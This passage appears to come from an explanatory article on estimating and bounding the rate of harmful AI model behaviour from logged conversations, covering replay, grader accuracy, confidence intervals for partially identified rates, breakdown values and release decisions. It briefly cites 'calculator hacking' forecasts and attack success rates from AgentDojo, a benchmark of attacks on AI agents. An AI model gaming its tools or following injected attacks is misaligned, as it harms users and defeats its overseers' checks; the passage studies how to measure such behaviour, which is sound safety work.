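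Replay assumes that replayed responses have the same distribution as real ones, and response weighting assumes that the response probabilities are correct under both the logged and new models. If the relevant assumption fails, the estimate can be far too low, as OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was. A developer can look for such faults by having a deployed model replay its own conversations, or by checking that an unchanged copy of the logged model gets weights of 1. Neither check covers a tool that only the new model uses.

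The grader's assumed minimum accuracy must hold for the current model's responses. If the grader now misses more failures than the developer assumes, the upper bound is too low. The developer can test this assumption by having people label a new sample of responses, though they may overlook the same well-hidden failures as the grader.

The last condition is a limit on the combined effect of all uncorrected shifts. Suppose no context has more than doubled in frequency, real conditions raise the rate in any context by at most half, and the grader catches at least 80% of cases. Applied separately to a rate of 12 per 100,000, these limits give upper bounds of 24, 18 and 15, all within the standard of 30, but together they give 12 × 2 × 1.5 / 0.8 = 45. The developer can test the combined limit on contexts and environment by comparing earlier forecasts with later rates. If the same grader produced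 both, this comparison is a weak test of the grader's errors. Even if the limit has held for past releases, it may not hold for the first release with a new tool.

When a condition fails, the developer can usually still make a narrower claim.

| What is missing | Claim the developer can still make |
|---|---|
| A fixed model version | The average rate of the versions that ran in March |
| A known or limited mix of contexts | The current model's rate on last month's contexts |
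| The uncovered share in current use | The current model's rate among the kinds of response that the logs cover |
| Faithful replay | The current model's rate in the test environment |
| Grader accuracy on current responses | The rate at which this grader flags the current model's responses |
| A limit on some other shift | The current model's rate if that shift is zero |

Several conditions may fail at once. Strictly, the 12 per 100,000 is the rate at which one grader flags the current model's simulated responses to last month's contexts. This rate is useful for comparing versions or noticing a sudden rise, but it isn't a bound on the rate of the behaviour in current use.

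### What published evaluations record

Outsiders can check these conditions only if the developer keeps the right records. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models. For 14 of them, the available evidence was enough to reconstruct the evaluation's past results and analyse what followed from those results.

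The reported breakdown covers 103 of the 110 failures. In 47 cases, the evidence was not tied firmly enough to the original result. Another 35 lacked the observations needed for a comparison, and nine lacked the judge's decisions. Running the test again would not fill these gaps, because a new run produces evidence about a new event.

The census doesn't show that the 110 results were wrong. It covers one version of one collection, and people can run a test without an archive of its past results. But a developer building bounds from old evaluations can't recalculate the uncovered share or the grader's accuracy without the original responses and verdicts. Qin and Tong recommend publishing each result with its observations, the judge's version, the rules for exclusions and missing data, the averaging method and the exact claim.

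Reports from the largest developers may not be much better. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both cases and trials.

### Confidence intervals for a range

Even when all six conditions hold, the developer has only estimates of the two bounds. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish a confidence interval that contains the whole identified set 95% of the time from one that contains the true value 95% of the time. The second criterion is easier to meet, because an interval that contains the whole set also contains the true value.

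A developer who wants to know the model's rate needs only the second. Let $\hat\theta_L$ and $\hat\theta_U$ be the estimated bounds and $s_L$ and $s_U$ their standard errors. Imbens and Manski's interval is

$$\big[\,\hat\theta_L-c\,s_L,\;\;\hat\theta_U+c\,s_U\,\big],$$

where the critical value $c$ solves

$$\Phi\!\left(c+\frac{\hat\theta_U-\hat\theta_L}{\max(s_L,s_U)}\right)-\Phi(-c)=0.95$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

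If the bounds coincide, the equation gives the usual $c = 1.96$. If they are far apart, the first term is almost 1 and $c$ is about 1.645. The true value can then be close to at most one end. If it is at the upper end, the interval misses it only when the upper estimate is much too low, so the whole 5% risk of error can go on that side. Nobody knows which end is relevant, so the interval uses the same $c$ at both. The value of $c$ falls quickly as the bounds move apart, to 1.68 at one standard error and about 1.65 at two.

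In the bicycle survey, the town approached 1,000 people and the bounds were 24% and 44%. With $c=1.645$, the interval for the true share runs from 21.8% to 46.6%. With $c=1.96$, it would run from 21.4% to 47.1%. The interval is only slightly narrower with the smaller $c$ because most of the width comes from the missing answers.

Imbens and Manski show that always using 1.645, though simpler, could let coverage fall to nearly 90% when the bounds are very close. A survey with one missing answer would also get a shorter interval than a complete survey, which makes no sense.

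Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general proof implicitly requires the estimated width to become unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. Worst-case bounds satisfy this, because the upper estimate equals the lower one plus the observed share of missing cases, so the two can't cross. For bounds from separate sources, which can cross, Stoye offers an alternative that allows for the correlation between the two estimates and treats a very small estimated width as zero when choosing the critical values. If the estimates cross by a wide margin, the resulting interval is empty, which is a sign to the developer that an assumption is probably false.

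A very short interval is more dangerous than an empty one because it looks precise. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) addresses this for two independent estimates by combining two intervals. The first extends the estimated bounds by 1.645 standard errors at each end. The second takes an average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and adds 1.96 of the average's standard errors on each side.

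Suppose one audit gives a lower bound of 40 per 100,000 with a standard error of 6, and a separate audit gives an upper bound of 30 with a standard error of 8. The first interval runs from 30.1 to 43.2. The second runs from 26.2 to 45.2 and contains the first, so the developer reports the second. If the bounds crossed because an assumption was false, the 95% guarantee applies only to a compromise value between the two bounds, and the developer should look for the false assumption before relying on the interval.

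For worst-case bounds, the original method is the better choice. In *On the Power Properties of Inference for Parameters with Interval Identified Sets*, Bugni, Obradović and colleagues (2024) prove that when the estimated lower bound can't exceed the estimated upper bound, the original method rules out false values at least as well as Stoye's alternatives in large samples.

A release decision may need only an upper limit. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) notes that when the lower bound is known to be zero, it is enough to add 1.645 standard errors to the upper estimate. The resulting interval covers both the true value and the whole identified set.

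### Sampling error with few cases or none

These formulas use a normal approximation, which fails when there are very few cases. If a sample of responses contains none, the estimated rate and its standard error are both zero, so the upper limit is too.

The exact calculation finds the rate at which an empty result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

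This is the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from emergency medicine to use it, or exact binomial intervals, for events that are rare or haven't occurred. Kaur calculates that no failures in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or 570 per 100,000. A developer needs about 10,000 responses without a case to lower the limit to 30 per 100,000.

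The same rule applies to the uncovered share. If 10,000 current responses include no uncovered ones, the share could still be 0.03%. In the worst case, uncovered responses alone would add 30 per 100,000, which is the developer's entire allowance.

The rule also assumes independent responses. Suppose the 10,000 responses come from 400 customers, 25 from each, and the correlation between two responses to the same customer is $\rho=0.1$. To correct for this correlation, statisticians divide the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of responses per customer. Here the divisor is 3.4, so the sample is equivalent to about 2,900 independent responses. The upper limit therefore rises from 30 to roughly 100 per 100,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Sampling one response from each of 10,000 customers would avoid most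 of the problem.

Setting the decision rule before seeing the result also helps. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none in 20 components. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance the study had set in advance. The study limits its claim to components sampled in the same way and does not claim that the evaluator never raises false alarms.

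### Release decisions and breakdown values

An upper bound below the developer's limit supports release, and a lower bound above it counts against release. If the limit lies inside the interval, the bounds don't settle the decision.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, state the general principle that evidence determines an action only if the same action is right in every state of the world compatible with that evidence. If two possible worlds would produce identical logs, but the model is safe to release in only one of them, no rule based on the logs can be right in both. Rescoring the logs can't solve this, because the new scores would also be identical. New measurements can help, as can an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

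In a simulation, Mansouri and Arai calibrated 95% prediction intervals on a measured outcome and then applied them to a related, unmeasured outcome, which was the one of interest. The intervals contained 95% of the measured values but only 10% of the unmeasured ones.

The forecast of 12 per 100,000 supports release only under some assumption about how far current use differs from the replay. With a ratio limit $\Lambda$ on the change in contexts, and no other uncorrected shift, the upper bound is $12\Lambda$. It reaches the developer's limit of 30 at

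$$\Lambda=\frac{30}{12}=2.5.$$

This is the breakdown value of $\Lambda$, and readers can judge for themselves whether a shift of that size is plausible.

Allowing for sampling error lowers the breakdown value. If the forecast rests on 24 cases in 200,000 replies, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 16.9 per 100,000, and the breakdown value falls to 30/16.9, or about 1.8. At $\Lambda=2$, the estimated upper bound is 24 per 100,000, which is within the standard of 30, but allowing for sampling error raises the bound to 34. If the developer replayed 500,000 contexts and found the same rate, the bound with sampling error would be 29.8, just within the standard.

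At least three of OpenAI's 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low by more than a factor of 2.5, which suggests that even this factor is a small margin for all shifts combined.

When two assumptions are in doubt, the breakdown value becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier (2017) call a *breakdown frontier* in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. The curve separates the combinations of assumptions that guarantee the conclusion from those that do not. They draw a one-sided confidence band below the estimated curve, so that with about 95% confidence every combination under the band guarantees the conclusion.

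For the forecast of 12, take a ratio limit $\Lambda$ and an uncovered share $\varepsilon$. Ignoring sampling error, the frontier is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,12\,\Lambda+100{,}000\,\varepsilon=30.$$

If the contexts haven't changed, the developer can tolerate an uncovered share of up to 0.018%. The tolerable share falls to 0.006% at $\Lambda=2$ and to zero at $\Lambda=2.5$. A developer whose new tool appears in even 0.1% of responses is far outside the frontier at every $\Lambda$, so discussing the ratio limit would be pointless until somebody has graded the tool's use.

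We can also describe the margin as the distance to the nearest mix of contexts that would overturn the claim. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) proposes reporting this distance, comparing it with shifts that have occurred, and calculating how large a sample would reveal such a shift.

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 per 100,000 chat responses and 40 per 100,000 agentic ones. The overall rate exceeds 30 per 100,000 only if agentic use rises above two-thirds. If agentic use starts at 20%, the developer could probably detect such a large change from a few dozen current contexts. Now suppose instead that the behaviour occurs in 12 per 100,000 responses, all to one unusual request that always triggers it. The rate exceeds 30 once that request grows from 0.012% to more than 0.03% of contexts. To detect this change, the developer would need tens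 of thousands of contexts and would have to know which request to count.

### Comparing two models on the same contexts

A developer choosing between two versions can sometimes be certain which is safer even when their intervals overlap. Suppose replay gives these rates, and the agentic share of current use is somewhere between 10% and 60%.

| | Version A, per 100,000 | Version B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
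| Chat | 10 | 15 |
| Agentic | 40 | 50 |
| Overall, if 10% to 60% of use is agentic | 13 to 28 | 18.5 to 36 |

The overall intervals overlap between 18.5 and 28. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference, B minus A, of anything from −9.5 to 23. But that calculation gives A the riskiest mix of contexts and B the safest, whereas the developer wants to know how they would compare with the same users. If $s$ is the agentic share, the difference is

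$$(15+35s)-(10+30s)=5+5s,$$

which lies between 5.5 and 8. Version B is worse at every possible mix.

This works because B is worse in both kinds of context. When each version is better in some contexts, the developer can still find a breakdown value. Let $D^+$ be the average excess of B's rate over A's, counting contexts where B is better as zero, and let $D^-$ be the average excess of A's rate over B's, counting contexts where A is better as zero. Under a ratio limit, B's rate minus A's is at least $D^+/\Lambda-\Lambda D^-$. With $D^+=9$ and $D^-=1$ per 100,000, B is certain to be worse if $\Lambda$ is below 3. The developer should compute these averages from rates for broad kinds of context, because single responses are too noisy to show where each version is better.

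The same reasoning applies to disputes about how to score a test. Qin and Tong recalculated published results for AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, under several documented scoring rules. Under one rule, the attack success rate was 20.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% for GPT-4o mini. A rule that conditions on whether the agent did its job reverses the order, with 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under every rule considered, between 1.1% and 3.8%. The results therefore identify the most resistant of the three models but not the second most resistant.

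Comparisons can also be conclusive without extra assumptions when few outcomes are missing. At the workshop that Saveski and colleagues studied, giving text similarity between 75% and 90% of the weight in assigning reviewers raised average expertise even under worst-case bounds. Above 90%, the new rule made many matches that the old one never could, and the bounds no longer showed whether expertise rose. The improvement between 75% and 90% is tentative, given the doubts about that study's margins for sampling error.

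### Choosing while the evidence is undecided

A developer may have to choose between two models before the interval is narrow enough to show which is better. Suppose the old model's rate is known to be 20 per 100,000, and the new model's rate is between 5 and 30. Both models meet the standard, and the developer wants the lower rate.

The worst-case rule picks the option with the lowest upper bound, which is the old model, at 20 per 100,000 against 30 for the new one. *Minimax regret* instead picks the option that could fall least short of the best choice the developer could have made with full knowledge. Releasing the new model could be up to 10 per 100,000 worse than keeping the old one, and keeping the old one could be up to 15 worse than releasing the new one, so minimax regret picks the new model.

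The worst-case rule ignores potential gains. It would reject a new model with a range of 0 to 21 even if that model could eliminate the behaviour and would be at most slightly worse than the old one. Minimax regret counts the potential gain, but its result depends on how the developer values gains and losses. If an increase in harm counts twice as much as an equal decrease, the new model's greatest regret becomes 20, and the rule again favours the old model. Developers should therefore decide how to weigh gains against losses before looking at the intervals.

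The developer can also split the traffic. With equal weights, sending 60% to the new model limits the regret to 6 per 100,000 either way. A smaller trial release also produces real data about the new model. Neither option is suitable if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Mansouri and Arai relax their principle by accepting any action whose regret is below a chosen tolerance in every state compatible with the evidence. In this example, a developer who can tolerate regret of 10 per 100,000 can release the new model now. Otherwise, the developer needs more data or a split.

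Kaur instead proposes a rule based on probabilities. Release is justified if the odds that the model has the higher of two rates are low enough, given how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. For example, suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the developer starts with even odds between rates of 10 and 5 per 100,000. If no cases were found, it would take about 92,000 independent responses to justify release.

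This rule uses more information than worst-case methods do, but the developer has to supply the starting odds, because logs compatible with a range of rates can't. Waiting for a result with no cases is also impractical, because a model with the acceptable rate of 5 per 100,000 would average 4.6 cases in 92,000 responses and would show none only about 1% of the time. The developer would do better to take a larger sample and allow a fixed number of cases.

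### Which data to collect next

More data are worth buying only if they could change the decision. Mansouri and Arai tested a rule that acts when the existing evidence seems sufficient to decide a case and otherwise pays for the missing measurement. On chemical compounds, with seven laboratory tests serving as evidence about an eighth, the rule reduced wrong decisions from 1.19% to 0.027%. But it decided only 0.66% of cases from the existing evidence and measured the rest, so nearly all the improvement came from measuring the answer directly. The rule would save money only if a measurement cost less than about 1.2% of the cost of a wrong decision.

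The rule treated a group of compounds as settled after 50 or more unanimous results. At 95% confidence, 50 unanimous results rule out only disagreement rates above 5.8%, so a developer studying a rare behaviour would need far larger groups.

Such a developer can instead calculate how much each purchase would lower the upper bound. In the earlier example, 24 cases in 200,000 replays gave an upper sampling limit of 16.9 per 100,000. Suppose contexts may have shifted by a factor of 2, real conditions may raise the rate by a factor of 1.5, and the grader catches at least 80% of cases. Another 0.1% of current responses use a new tool, and nobody has graded them. The upper bound is then about 163 per 100,000, of which the new tool contributes 100.

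| Extra data | Upper bound, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 163 |
| 300,000 more replays at the same rate | 156 |
| Labels showing that the grader catches at least 90% of cases | 156 |
| Tests showing that real conditions raise the rate by at most 10% | 146 |
| Replays of 200,000 current contexts, again with 24 cases | 132 |
| 300 graded uses of the new tool, with no case | 64 |

Grading 300 uses of the new tool does far more than 300,000 extra replays. (The last row adds two separate 95% limits. To keep 95% confidence in their sum, the developer could use a 97.5% limit for each, which would need about 370 graded uses and a slightly higher replay limit.)

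Once the new tool contributes only 1 per 100,000, the best next step becomes replaying current contexts, which lowers the bound from 64 to about 33. Either the better labels or the tests of real conditions would then bring it below the developer's limit of 30.
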